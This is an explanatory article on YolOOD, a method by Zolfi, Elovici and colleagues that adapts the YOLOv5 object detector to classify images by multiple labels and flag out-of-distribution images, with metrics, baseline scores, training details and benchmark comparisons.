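# YolOOD: detecting unfamiliar images with object-detection methods, by Yuval Elovici and colleagues

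## The task: flagging images that contain nothing the classifier knows

YolOOD is a computer-vision method that uses one neural network both to label an image with every class that applies and to flag images that contain none of the objects the network was trained to recognise. Researchers call this flagging out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, where the "distribution" is the range of data from which the training images came. Zolfi, Amit and colleagues (2024) built YolOOD by altering YOLO, an object detector, which is a program that finds the objects in a picture and draws a rectangle around each.

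Flagging unfamiliar images is a separate task because a classifier's confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether an image is familiar. The usual classifier gives each class a probability, and the probabilities must add up to 100%. Given a photo of a lamp, a network that has only learned dogs and cats still has to divide that 100% between dog and cat, and the split need not be even. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits. On average, the network gave its top digit a probability of 91%. They attribute this to the softmax, the function that produces the probabilities. It uses exponentials, so a small lead in the network's raw outputs becomes a large lead in probability.

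Two years earlier, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had produced images that people could not recognise but that networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. They found those images by deliberately searching for high confidence. The noise result is more worrying for everyday use because nobody had tuned the noise to fool a network. Overconfident predictions on unknown samples are still a problem, and Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, give them as the reason for their work on OOD detection. A system that notices an unfamiliar input can switch to a cautious default or pass the decision to a person.

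Seven people wrote the YolOOD paper. Alon Zolfi, Guy Amit, Amit Baras, Yuval Elovici and Asaf Shabtai were at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, and Satoru Koda and Ikuya Morikawa were at Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company. Elovici, a security researcher, is listed sixth. The paper does not list individual contributions, so its ideas should be credited to the whole team.

Zolfi, Amit and colleagues posted a preprint on 5 December 2022 titled *YolOOD: Utilizing Object Detection Concepts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, without the word "Multi-Label" that appears in the final title. The preprint already addressed the multi-label task and defined an OOD image the same way, but it used fewer datasets and an earlier form of the score. One of its OOD sets came from TACO, a collection of litter photos. The team revised the paper in November 2023 and published the final version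 in June 2024 at CVPR, a major computer-vision conference, in Seattle.

Elovici and Fujitsu already had a formal tie. On 16 November 2021, Fujitsu (2021) announced a three-year research agreement with the university's technology-transfer company and a new centre in Israel, the Fujitsu Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. Elovici headed its team of about 20 researchers, which included Shabtai. One of the first projects was to apply an OOD detection model to product malfunctions and to new kinds of threat, such as attacks on drones and fraud in network communications. The subject is close to YolOOD's, and some of the same people were involved, but the CVPR paper does not mention the centre, so calling YolOOD one of its products would be a guess.

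### Which images count as out-of-distribution

In multi-label classification, the model decides separately whether each class is present, so a street photo can be labeled "person, car, dog", whereas in multi-class classification every image belongs to exactly one class. With $N_c$ classes, the correct multi-label answer for an image is a list of $N_c$ zeros and ones.

A multi-label classifier can also output zero for every class, but it doesn't do so reliably when an image is unfamiliar. In *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021) show a photo that contains none of the classes their network was trained on but still strongly activates its "bird" output. Researchers have therefore looked for a separate test for unfamiliar images.

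The YolOOD paper uses Wang and colleagues' rule for which images that test should catch: an image is OOD if none of its objects belongs to a trained class. One of the paper's training sets has 20 classes, which include dog but not lamp. For a model trained on that set, the rule sorts three photos as follows.

- A dog: in-distribution.
- A lamp: OOD.
- A dog beside a lamp: in-distribution, because one trained object is enough.

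The right output for the third photo is "dog", with no alarm. A detector can therefore do this task perfectly and still ignore an unfamiliar object, as long as a familiar one is in the same image. The rule also ignores appearance, so a dog in thick fog is in-distribution even if every training photo showed dogs in sunshine.

### Scores, thresholds and three measures

All the methods in this field reduce an image $x$ to a single number, the OOD score $S(x)$, and compare it with a threshold $\tau$:

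$$G(x)=\begin{cases}1 \text{ (in-distribution)} & \text{if } S(x)\ge\tau\\ 0 \text{ (OOD)} & \text{if } S(x)<\tau\end{cases}$$

A high OOD score means, despite the name, that the image looks familiar. The user can set the threshold $\tau$ with in-distribution images alone, typically at the value that accepts 95% of them.

In the measures of success, "positive" means in-distribution, the reverse of what anyone used to smoke alarms or medical tests would expect. A false positive is therefore an unfamiliar image that the detector lets through.

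Suppose a detector scores 20 in-distribution photos and 10 OOD photos. Eighteen of the in-distribution photos score above 0.80, and the other two score 0.40 and 0.15. Eight of the OOD photos score below 0.10, and the other two score 0.50 and 0.70.

**FPR95** is the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%, so lower is better. The threshold must be 0.40 to accept 95% of the in-distribution photos (19 out of 20). Two of the ten OOD photos score higher than that, so FPR95 is 20%.

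**AUROC** is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution photo scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD photo. Here the in-distribution photo scores higher in 196 of the 200 pairs, so AUROC is 98%. Random scoring would give 50%. AUROC covers every threshold, while FPR95 is measured at one that a user might set. At that threshold, this detector still lets through one OOD photo in five.

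**AUPR** is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted photos that are in-distribution, and recall is the share of in-distribution photos that the detector accepts. At the threshold of 0.40, precision is 19 out of 21, or 90%, and recall is 95%. The area over all thresholds is about 99%.

Of the three measures, only AUPR depends on the ratio of in-distribution to OOD photos. With 100 OOD photos instead of 10, and the same distribution of scores, FPR95 stays at 20% and AUROC at 98%, but precision at the 0.40 threshold drops to 19 out of 39. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn about this, and note that a random detector's AUPR is roughly the share of positives in the test. One of the YolOOD tests has 40,670 in-distribution images and 11,669 OOD images, so random scoring would already give an AUPR of about 78%, which makes a high AUPR on that test less impressive.

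### Five earlier scores

The YolOOD paper compares its method with five older scores. Most of them start from the logits $f_1(x),\dots,f_{N_c}(x)$, the network's raw outputs, one per class. A multi-label network converts each logit to a probability separately with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(f)=1/(1+e^{-f})$.

**Maximum softmax probability** (MSP) is the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, the probability of the top class:

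$$\text{MSP}(x)=\max_n \frac{e^{f_n(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

A top probability of 91% for noise is absurd, but Hendrycks and Gimpel found that unfamiliar inputs still tend to get lower top probabilities than familiar ones, and that difference is enough to make a threshold useful. Multi-label images are harder because softmax makes the class probabilities add up to 1. If a photo shows a dog and a cat equally clearly, neither class can get more than half of the probability, so the photo can be flagged as unfamiliar even though both animals are familiar.

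**MaxLogit** removes the competition by taking the largest logit as it stands:

$$\text{MaxLogit}(x)=\max_n f_n(x)$$

The task comes from *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), who also set up the first multi-label experiments on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. When they applied a softmax to multi-label logits to use maximum softmax probability (MSP), AUROC on one dataset dropped by 19.6%.

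**ODIN** is a refinement of MSP by Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. It makes two changes. It divides the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax, and it first shifts every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top score $S$:

$$\tilde{x}=x-\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(-\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

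The shift can raise the scores of in-distribution images more than those of OOD images, which widens the gap between the two groups. For multi-label networks, the supplement to *YolOOD* gives an adapted version with the sigmoid in place of the softmax:

$$\text{ODIN}(x)=\max_n \sigma\big(f_n(\tilde{x})/T\big)$$

Without the pixel shift, the temperature $T$ in this version doesn't affect how ODIN ranks images. The sigmoid always rises with its input, so ODIN ranks them in the same order as MaxLogit. In the YolOOD comparison, tuning set the shift to zero, so the two methods got identical results.

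The **Mahalanobis** score uses the network's internal features instead of its logits. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced it. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of numbers that some inner layer produces for the image, $\mu_n$ the average of those lists over the training images of class $n$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. The score is the negative of the squared distance to the nearest class average:

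$$M(x)=\max_n\; -\big(\phi(x)-\mu_n\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu_n\big)$$

The full method also shifts the pixels, much as ODIN does, and combines the scores of several layers. It assumes that the features of each class form one bell-shaped cloud. Wang and colleagues doubt that this suits multi-label images. Their doubt is reasonable, because a photo of a dog on a bus may not lie near the average dog photo or the average bus photo.

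**JointEnergy**, which Wang and colleagues designed for the multi-label case, adds up evidence from all the classes:

$$\text{JointEnergy}(x)=\sum_{n=1}^{N_c}\log\big(1+e^{f_n(x)}\big)$$

The logarithm keeps absent classes from adding much to the sum. Each term is close to the logit itself when the logit is large and positive, and close to zero when it is large and negative. A plain sum of logits would let dozens of absent classes outweigh the few present ones. When Wang and colleagues tried this, FPR95 on one dataset was 95.46%, compared with 43.53% for MaxLogit.

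They also interpret the sum theoretically. If the labels are independent of one another given the image, JointEnergy is, up to a constant, the log-likelihood of the image given that every label is present, plus a multiple of the image's log-density. This quantity is strange because there are 80 classes and no photo contains them all. The simpler argument, that several recognised objects are better evidence than one, supports the score well enough.

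An invented network with three classes shows how much the choice of score can matter.

| Photo | Dog logit | Cat logit | Car logit | MSP | MaxLogit | JointEnergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 2.0 | 1.8 | −3.0 | 0.548 | 2.0 | 4.13 |
| Lamp | 2.3 | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0.990 | 2.3 | 2.49 |
| Dog alone | 2.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0.987 | 2.0 | 2.22 |

The classifier gives the lamp a slightly higher dog score than it gives the real dog. MaxLogit therefore ranks the lamp as more familiar than the photo of the dog and the cat, and no threshold can accept that photo and reject the lamp. JointEnergy reverses the order because it adds the dog's contribution of 2.13 to the cat's 1.95, and the total is well above the lamp's single strong output. MSP does worst because the dog and the cat split the probability.

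Wang and colleagues report a real pair of this kind. A photo labelled dog, car, chair and person has a MaxLogit score of 1.63, against 2.14 for the OOD photo that activates "bird". The JointEnergy scores are 3.23 and 2.19, which is the right order. (A logit of 2.14 would by itself add 2.25 to the sum, so the first two figures are probably the largest single terms of JointEnergy and not raw logits. The ranking is the same either way.)

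JointEnergy does not fix the case in the last row of the table. A dog alone has no second object to add to the total, and it ranks below the lamp on all three scores. Pooling the class outputs cannot help here, so the detector would need further evidence that the picture contains a familiar object.

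## How to turn a YOLO detector into a classifier that flags unfamiliar images

YOLO gives each part of an image an objectness score, an estimate of how likely that part is to contain an object of any trained class. Class scores lack this evidence. YolOOD keeps the objectness score and drops the outputs used to draw rectangles around objects.

### From detector to classifier

Zolfi and colleagues start from the small version of YOLOv5, a detector from the company Ultralytics. This version has about 7.1 million adjustable parameters, about 4.1 million of them in the backbone. The backbone turns the image into features, the numbers that describe what each region looks like. The remaining parameters are in three detection heads, which process those features on grids with different cell sizes. The cells are 32 pixels wide in the coarsest grid, 16 in the middle one and 8 in the finest, so a 640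 by 640 pixel image gives grids of 20, 40 and 80 cells a side. The coarse grid mainly detects large objects and the fine grid small ones.

In the original detector, every cell makes three predictions, called candidates. Each starts from an anchor box, a preset rectangle that the network shifts and resizes to fit the object. With $N_c$ classes, a candidate consists of $4+1+N_c$ numbers: four for the bounding box, one objectness score and one score per class. YOLO discards candidates with low objectness, then those whose objectness multiplied by their best class score is low, and finally duplicates that mark the same object.

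A classifier has to name the objects in a photo without saying where they are. YolOOD therefore replaces the last layer of each head with one that outputs only $1+N_c$ numbers per cell. Without boxes there is no use for anchors either, so each cell makes one candidate:

$$20^2+40^2+80^2=400+1{,}600+6{,}400=8{,}400$$

The original detector makes 25,200. For a training set with 20 classes, each candidate shrinks from 25 numbers to 21.

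### What the model learns from the background

The central argument for YolOOD is that it learns to ignore the unlabelled parts of a photo. Suppose a training photo shows a dog in a living room, with a bounding box around the dog and nothing around the lamp. Training sets the correct objectness to 1 at the dog and 0 at the lamp, so the network learns to ignore the lamp. An ordinary classifier receives only the label "dog" for the whole photo, so if dogs and lamps often appear together, it can learn to treat lamps as evidence of dogs.

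Zolfi and colleagues call this "passive negative learning". Some earlier methods learn from negative examples in a separate collection of OOD images, whereas YolOOD finds them in its own training photos.

Those examples cover only things that appear near trained objects. Lamps, cabinets and picture frames are among the ten most frequent classes in one of the paper's OOD test sets, and they are so common indoors that the training photos probably contain many of them. The other OOD set includes whales, which rarely appear in photos with dogs or chairs. To reject a whale, the network has to generalise from the irrelevant things it saw in training. The paper gives no results for individual OOD classes, so it doesn't show whether YolOOD rejects lamps more easily than whales.

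Training on background may also do little to help the model reject unfamiliar objects that closely resemble familiar ones. When a user of Ultralytics' documentation wanted to tell 16 genuine Chinese symbols from 15 fakes, Glenn Jocher, the listed author of YOLOv5, advised labelling the fakes explicitly because this "typically reduces false positives" compared with leaving them unlabelled. He gave no measurements, but his advice fits the logic of the method, because a few look-alikes among thousands of background cells have little influence on training.

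A known object that the annotators missed causes the opposite problem. If a photo shows two dogs and only one has a box, the target objectness for the second dog is 0, so training pushes the network to ignore it. How much this matters depends on which dogs the annotators miss. If they missed one in ten at random, the objectness that minimises the training error would be about 0.9 for every dog instead of 1. That would do little harm, because the scores for all dogs would fall by about the same amount and the threshold could be lowered to match. If they mostly missed small, distant or half-hidden dogs, the network would learn low objectness for those dogs and could flag a photo with one distant dog as unfamiliar. Zolfi and colleagues did not test this, which they could have done by deleting some boxes and training again.

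### Which cells report an object

The YolOOD paper describes the original detector as using one cell in each grid to detect an object, the cell that contains the centre of the object's box. One cell is enough to draw one box. YolOOD doesn't draw boxes, so several cells can detect the same object, and the network can learn from more of the object's appearance.

Making every cell in the box responsible would go too far, because boxes are rectangular and most objects are not. The corners of a box around a dog mostly show floor or grass. YolOOD therefore uses a fraction $p_k$ of the box, measured outwards from its centre, with a separate value for each head $k$. Let the centre fall in cell $(x_k,y_k)$, and let the box be $W_r$ cells wide and $H_r$ cells high on that grid. Cell $(i,j)$ is responsible if

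$$|i-x_k|\le p_k\frac{W_r}{2}\quad\text{and}\quad |j-y_k|\le p_k\frac{H_r}{2}$$

When $p_k=0$, only the centre cell is responsible, and when $p_k=1$, the responsible cells cover the whole box. Zolfi and colleagues recommend 0.0 for the coarse grid, 0.1 for the middle one and 0.5 for the fine one. For a dog whose box is 320 pixels wide and 192 high, those values give the following cells.

| Grid | Box size in cells | $p_k$ | Responsible cells |
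|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 10 × 6 | 0.0 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| 40 × 40 | 20 × 12 | 0.1 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| 80 × 80 | 40 × 24 | 0.5 | 21 × 13 = 273 |

On the middle grid, the rule allows $0.1\times20/2=1$ cell on either side of the centre, which makes three columns. It allows 0.6 of a cell above and below, so only the centre row qualifies. On the fine grid, it allows 10 cells on either side and 6 above and below. Because $p_k$ shrinks both the width and the height, a value of 0.5 covers roughly a quarter of the box's area.

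The dog has 277 responsible cells in total, and the correct objectness for the other 8,123 is 0, even though some of them show parts of the dog. On the coarse grid, the box spans about 60 cells, and training treats all but one of them as containing no object. Under the paper's formula, the negative examples therefore include much of the area inside the labelled boxes, although the paper describes them as areas outside. As a result, the coarse head learns to predict high objectness at the centres of objects and low objectness over the rest of them.

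### How the team chose the fractions

The team chose the three fractions by testing values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with $p_1<p_2<p_3$ from the coarsest grid to the finest. They trained a model for each of the 165 combinations and ranked the models by mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well a model recognises the classes it was trained on. They took the 20 best models, counted how often each value appeared for each head, and combined the counts across the three training datasets. The most frequent values were 0.0, 0.1 and 0.5.

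This procedure ranks the models without any OOD images, so the team did not tune the fractions to the OOD tests. They recommend the same values for every dataset. But because they counted the values for each head separately, the recommended combination may not be the one that scored best.

The ranges that worked well were similar on all three datasets: about 0 to 0.2 for the coarse grid, 0.1 to 0.4 for the middle one and 0.3 to 0.7 for the fine one. The team built the rising order into the search, so the low values are more informative. The three fractions average 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 over all 165 combinations, so the best models used clearly smaller areas than a random pick would have.

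Covering the whole box gave a lower mAP, which the team attributes to the background inside the box. The search supports this only for the fine grid, because each fraction had to be larger than the one before, so only $p_3$ could reach 1. No model used the whole box on all three grids.

### The two training losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. Both of YolOOD's losses use binary cross-entropy, which compares a raw output $z$ with a correct answer $t$ of 0 or 1:

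$$\ell(z,t)=-t\log\sigma(z)-(1-t)\log\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)$$

If the correct answer is 0, a sigmoid score $\sigma(z)$ of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes are heavily penalized.

For a candidate $c$, let $o_c$ be the raw objectness output and $s_{c,n}$ the raw output for class $n$, with $\hat{o}_c$ and $\hat{s}_{c,n}$ as the correct answers. The objectness loss adds up the cost over the set $\mathcal{C}$ of all 8,400 candidates:

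$$L_{\text{obj}}=\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\ell(o_c,\hat{o}_c)$$

The class loss does the same for every class score, but multiplies each term by the correct objectness:

$$L_{\text{cls}}=\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\hat{o}_c\sum_{n=1}^{N_c}\ell(s_{c,n},\hat{s}_{c,n})$$

The total loss is the unweighted sum of the two losses. Each class is scored separately, so a cell where a dog overlaps a chair can have 1 as the correct answer for both.

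The factor $\hat{o}_c$ is 0 in every cell that is not responsible for an object, so the class loss there is 0 whatever the network outputs. In the example, only 277 cells train the class scores. A cell over the lamp could give "dog" a score of 0.96, and the class loss would not penalize it. YolOOD relies on the objectness score to reject background, so the class scores are unsafe to use alone.

The team trained the model for 30 passes over the data. The backbone started with weights from a YOLOv5 detector trained on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday photos with 80 labelled classes. The backbone's learning rate was a tenth of the rate for the other layers, so its existing features changed slowly while the new layers learned from scratch.

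### From 8,400 candidates to labels and one score

To label an image, Zolfi and colleagues multiply each candidate's objectness by each of its class scores. The image's score for class $n$ is the highest product anywhere on the three grids:

$$y_n=\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\;\sigma(o_c)\,\sigma(s_{c,n})$$

The OOD score uses the same products but combines them differently. For each class, it takes the highest product in each head's set of candidates $\mathcal{C}_k$, adds the three results, and keeps the total of the best class:

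$$\text{YolOOD}(x)=\max_{n}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}_k}\;\sigma(o_c)\,\sigma(s_{c,n})$$

Each head contributes at most 1, so the score lies between 0 and 3. The invented numbers below describe the best "dog" candidate in each head for a photo of a dog and a photo of a lamp.

| Head | Dog photo: objectness × class score | Lamp photo: objectness × class score |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86 | 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.05 |
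| Middle | 0.85 × 0.92 = 0.78 | 0.08 × 0.94 = 0.08 |
| Fine | 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 | 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 |
| Sum | 2.27 | 0.21 |

If "dog" is the best class in both photos, the OOD score is 2.27 for the dog photo and 0.21 for the lamp photo. The class scores alone would put the photos in the wrong order, because they add up to 2.77 for the dog and 2.80 for the lamp. Multiplying by the lamp photo's low objectness corrects this. It also prevents a false label, because the lamp photo's highest product for "dog" is 0.09, far below any sensible cut-off.

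Multiplying the two scores helps only when the objectness score is right. Both scores come from the same features, so an animal that looks like a dog could raise both. Foxes, which appear in one of the paper's OOD sets, are therefore a harder case than lamps.

Summing over the heads gives a higher score when they agree. Training assigns every object to all three grids, so a real dog should produce a response on each, while a false alarm on one grid adds at most 1. But the formula doesn't require the three responses to come from the same place in the image. It may also put small objects at a disadvantage, since a distant dog detected only on the fine grid cannot score above 1.

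Taking the maximum over classes keeps absent classes out of the score. If the score summed over 80 classes instead, 79 absent ones at 0.02 each would add 1.58, more than half of what a fully recognised class can reach. A photo also needs only one clearly recognised object, so a dog alone can score as high as a dog beside a cat. Under JointEnergy, the dog alone would score lower. The team tested other ways to combine heads and classes, and this one worked best on most of the training datasets.

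As with the earlier scores, the user sets the threshold from in-distribution images alone. At a threshold of 1.2, YolOOD would accept the dog photo and flag the lamp.

### Training without hand-drawn boxes

Most classification datasets list the objects in each photo without marking where they are, and drawing boxes by hand is slow. For these datasets, the team uses Grounding DINO, an object detector that locates the objects named in a text caption. The caption is the photo's labels joined together. If a photo is labelled "dog" and "chair", Grounding DINO looks for dogs and chairs, and its boxes replace hand-drawn ones. The trained classifier runs without Grounding DINO.

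The paper calls the version with automatic boxes YolOOD-a and the version with the datasets' original boxes YolOOD-o. YolOOD-a did somewhat worse in the OOD tests. Automatic boxes carry the same risk as the careless annotation described above, because any dog that Grounding DINO misses is treated as background.

Neither version of YolOOD trains on a separate set of OOD images, which is what matters most for Zolfi and colleagues' claim that the method doesn't depend on external data sources. Both versions do use outside data in other ways. The backbone had already been trained on MS-COCO's 117,266 training images before the team trained it on the 5,717 in PASCAL VOC, their smallest dataset. The team says that YolOOD also does substantially better when trained from scratch, but gives no figures.

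YolOOD-a relies on a second outside source, Grounding DINO. The paper doesn't specify what Grounding DINO was trained on, but 20 classes of PASCAL VOC photos would not be enough to teach a detector to find arbitrary named objects. YolOOD-a uses only the boxes Grounding DINO draws around familiar objects, so it still trains on no additional images. It is fair to say that YolOOD needs no OOD training set, but it does need either hand-drawn boxes or a second model to draw them.

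### Newer YOLO versions have no objectness score

YolOOD depends on objectness, an output that newer Ultralytics detectors lack. Ultralytics' glossary entry *Detection Head* lists objectness as an output of YOLOv1 through YOLOv5. YOLOv8 introduced a head without it, and Ultralytics has since added that head to YOLOv5, calling the result YOLOv5u. According to Ultralytics' documentation, the current code outputs only box values and class scores for each cell, so the detector has to reject background using the class scores alone. The latest release the company lists is YOLO26, from January 2026.

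YOLO27, its announced successor, brings back part of the idea during training. The two smallest models have an extra branch that learns to tell objects from background at every location, according to *What Is YOLO27?*, a preview by Roboflow, another computer-vision company. The software removes that branch when a user exports the model, so the exported detector doesn't give a score for whether a location contains an object.

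Researchers can still reproduce YolOOD exactly with the original YOLOv5 code, which keeps the older design, according to Ultralytics' *YOLO Architecture Explained*. Models trained with that code don't load in Ultralytics' current library. Moving the method to a newer YOLO would mean adding an objectness output and its loss, then retraining. The lack of pretrained weights for that output matters little, because YolOOD takes only its backbone from the pretrained detector and trains the heads from scratch. Zolfi and colleagues tested the method only on YOLOv5, so it is unknown whether it would work as well on a newer backbone.

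## How YolOOD compares with earlier methods

Zolfi and colleagues compared YolOOD with the five older scores on six pairings of familiar and unfamiliar images. YolOOD-o, the version trained with the datasets' original boxes, accepted the fewest unfamiliar images as familiar in all six. Its average FPR95 was 12.9%, against 19.8% for JointEnergy, the best of the older scores. However, it labels familiar images slightly less accurately. Most of the improvement seems to come from how the team trained the network, and little from the formula for the OOD score.

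### Datasets and models

The team trained separate models on three in-distribution datasets.

| Training set | Classes | Training images | In-distribution test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 20 | 5,717 | 10,991 |
| MS-COCO | 80 | 117,266 | 40,670 |
| Objects365in | 20 | 68,723 | 10,000 |

VOC and COCO are standard benchmarks. The team made Objects365in from Objects365, a large collection of photos with bounding boxes, by taking the 20 most common classes that don't appear in the OOD sets. These classes include person, chair, car, dog and umbrella.

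Earlier multi-label studies took their OOD images from ImageNet-22K, a very large collection of labelled photos, and from Textures, a set of surface patterns. Each of those images has only one label. The team considered this too simple a test, because the photos a multi-label classifier sees usually show several things at once, so they built two new OOD sets:

- Objects365out has 11,669 photos from 241 other Objects365 classes. Lamps, street lights, storage boxes and picture frames are among the most common.
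- NUS-WIDEout has 13,149 photos from 54 classes of NUS-WIDE, a collection of Flickr images. Many of the classes are scenes, such as beach, cityscape and sunset, and others are animals, such as foxes and tigers.

The team computed all five older scores with YOLO-cls, which has the same backbone as YolOOD and a similar size but uses three fully connected layers in place of the detection heads. For each training set, they trained five models of each kind from different random seeds and averaged the results. The paper mentions more than 500 trained models, but 495 of them were trained in the search for the responsible-cell fractions (165 combinations on each of three datasets).

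### Error rates on the six pairings

The table gives FPR95 in percent, with the standard deviation over the five models. Lower is better.

| Training set | OOD set | JointEnergy | YolOOD-a | YolOOD-o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Objects365out | 27.90 ± 1.29 | 18.37 ± 0.51 | 16.38 ± 0.70 |
| COCO | Objects365out | 14.80 ± 0.40 | 11.70 ± 0.15 | 11.53 ± 0.22 |
| Objects365in | Objects365out | 23.13 ± 0.42 | 18.40 ± 0.66 | 17.24 ± 0.33 |
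| VOC | NUS-WIDEout | 20.19 ± 1.78 | 21.24 ± 0.78 | 18.48 ± 0.76 |
| COCO | NUS-WIDEout | 8.29 ± 0.23 | 7.62 ± 0.37 | 4.40 ± 0.12 |
| Objects365in | NUS-WIDEout | 24.46 ± 1.55 | 12.19 ± 0.73 | 9.54 ± 0.57 |

In the first row, JointEnergy accepts about 3,256 of the 11,669 unfamiliar photos as familiar, while YolOOD-o accepts about 1,911, or about one in six. At this threshold, each method also wrongly flags about 550 of VOC's 10,991 familiar test photos.

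The other older scores did worse than JointEnergy in every pairing. Averaged over all six pairings, FPR95 was 24.8% for both MaxLogit and ODIN, 54.8% for MSP and 83.1% for Mahalanobis.

Zolfi and colleagues write that YolOOD outperforms all of these methods. YolOOD-o does so on FPR95 and AUROC, with the best average in every pairing, but its 1.7-point lead on VOC with NUS-WIDEout is uncertain. By a standard t-test on five models per method, a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two methods were equally good.

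The claim is weaker for YolOOD-a, which uses automatically generated boxes. JointEnergy has a lower FPR95 on VOC with NUS-WIDEout (20.19% against 21.24%), although the difference is smaller than the variation between JointEnergy's five models. JointEnergy also has a higher AUROC in two pairings and a higher AUPR in four.

Even YolOOD-o has a lower AUPR than JointEnergy in two pairings. In one of them, the team trained on Objects365in and tested on Objects365out. YolOOD-o's FPR95 was about six points lower than JointEnergy's, but the AUROCs were almost equal (95.97% and 95.84%), so JointEnergy must do better at some other thresholds. These are probably the strict ones, because JointEnergy has the higher AUPR (96.20% against 95.42%), and AUPR heavily penalises unfamiliar photos that score higher than most familiar ones. A user who wanted to accept only the highest-scoring photos might be better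 off with JointEnergy in this pairing.

The size of YolOOD-o's improvement also varies widely. On NUS-WIDEout, its FPR95 is 61% lower than JointEnergy's after training on Objects365in, but only 8% lower after training on VOC. VOC is by far the smallest training set, so its photos may show too few beaches and forests for the model to learn them as background, though the team didn't test this. Training on VOC still gave a 41% lower FPR95 than JointEnergy's on Objects365out, where household objects are common.

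### The cost in labelling accuracy

YolOOD also classifies images, but it recognises the classes it was trained on less well than YOLO-cls does. The difference in mAP is about 1 to 2% in the main text but larger in the supplement.

| Model | VOC | COCO | Objects365in |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-cls | 91.09 | 81.83 | 81.53 |
| YolOOD-o | 89.15 | 78.97 | 79.71 |
| YolOOD-a | 88.64 | 76.81 | 78.48 |

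YolOOD-o loses 1.8 to 2.9 points, and YolOOD-a loses 2.5 to 5.0. The largest loss is on COCO, the dataset with the most classes.

YolOOD's lower mAP affects the labels on familiar photos, while its better OOD detection helps only with unfamiliar ones, so whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often unfamiliar photos turn up. Someone who needs both accurate labels and good OOD detection could label photos with YOLO-cls and flag unfamiliar ones with YolOOD, but would then have to run two networks.

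### Where the improvement comes from

YolOOD differs from earlier methods in both its network and its score. To separate the effects of these two differences, the team ran a version of JointEnergy on the YolOOD network. The supplement also has results for an ordinary YOLO detector. This table shows the FPR95, in percent, from both tests alongside the main results.

| Training set | OOD set | JointEnergy on YOLO-cls | Ordinary YOLO | JointEnergy on YolOOD | YolOOD-o's own score |
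|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Objects365out | 27.90 | 40.57 | 17.41 | 16.38 |
| COCO | Objects365out | 14.80 | 20.03 | 7.10 | 11.53 |
| Objects365in | Objects365out | 23.13 | 28.64 | 15.91 | 17.24 |
| VOC | NUS-WIDEout | 20.19 | 29.90 | 23.66 | 18.48 |
| COCO | NUS-WIDEout | 8.29 | 7.20 | 4.65 | 4.40 |
| Objects365in | NUS-WIDEout | 24.46 | 17.99 | 11.51 | 9.54 |
| Average | | 19.8 | 24.1 | 13.4 | 12.9 |

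Moving JointEnergy to the YolOOD network lowers its average FPR95 from 19.8% to 13.4%. Replacing JointEnergy with YolOOD's own score on that network lowers the average by only another half a point, so the network matters much more than the choice between these two scores. On COCO with Objects365out, JointEnergy on the YolOOD network is clearly better than YolOOD's own score (7.10% against 11.53%). The exception to the network's benefit is VOC with NUS-WIDEout, where JointEnergy does worse on the YolOOD network than on YOLO-cls.

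The version of JointEnergy that runs on YolOOD also uses objectness, so it isn't quite the 2021 score. In the notation used earlier, it is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N_c}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}_k}\;\log\big(1+e^{o_c}\big)\,\log\big(1+e^{s_{c,n}}\big)$$

The formula in the CVPR paper has an extra minus sign, which would reverse the ranking. Both scores that did well on the YolOOD network multiply objectness by class evidence.

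The team also tested objectness and class scores separately. Objectness alone distinguished familiar from unfamiliar photos better than class scores alone, and the product of the two did better than either, except on Objects365in, where objectness alone did about as well as the product. The team suggests that class scores are less reliable on that dataset because its photos are more complex. That fits the training losses, which train only objectness to reject background.

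An ordinary YOLO detector also has objectness scores, but it does worse than JointEnergy on YOLO-cls in four of the six pairings. The team trained it with the same settings as YolOOD and used a similar OOD score. On VOC with Objects365out, it gave unfamiliar photos low scores, as it should, but its scores for familiar photos were spread over the whole range. Accepting 95% of the familiar photos therefore requires a very low threshold, which lets many unfamiliar ones through.

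Zolfi and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because ordinary YOLO devotes much of its training to box positions and makes only one cell per grid responsible for each object.

Results in the 2022 preprint strongly support the second reason. There, Zolfi and colleagues used a single fraction $p$ for all three grids and varied it from 0 to 1. The network had no box outputs at any setting, so only the number of responsible cells changed. This table compares two of the settings with JointEnergy on YOLO-cls, again in FPR95. The OOD sets were 20 classes from Objects365 and the litter photos of TACO.

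| Training set | OOD set | YolOOD, $p=0$ | YolOOD, $p=0.7$ | JointEnergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Objects365, 20 classes | 45.80 | 23.80 | 43.41 |
| COCO | Objects365, 20 classes | 52.74 | 28.69 | 40.61 |
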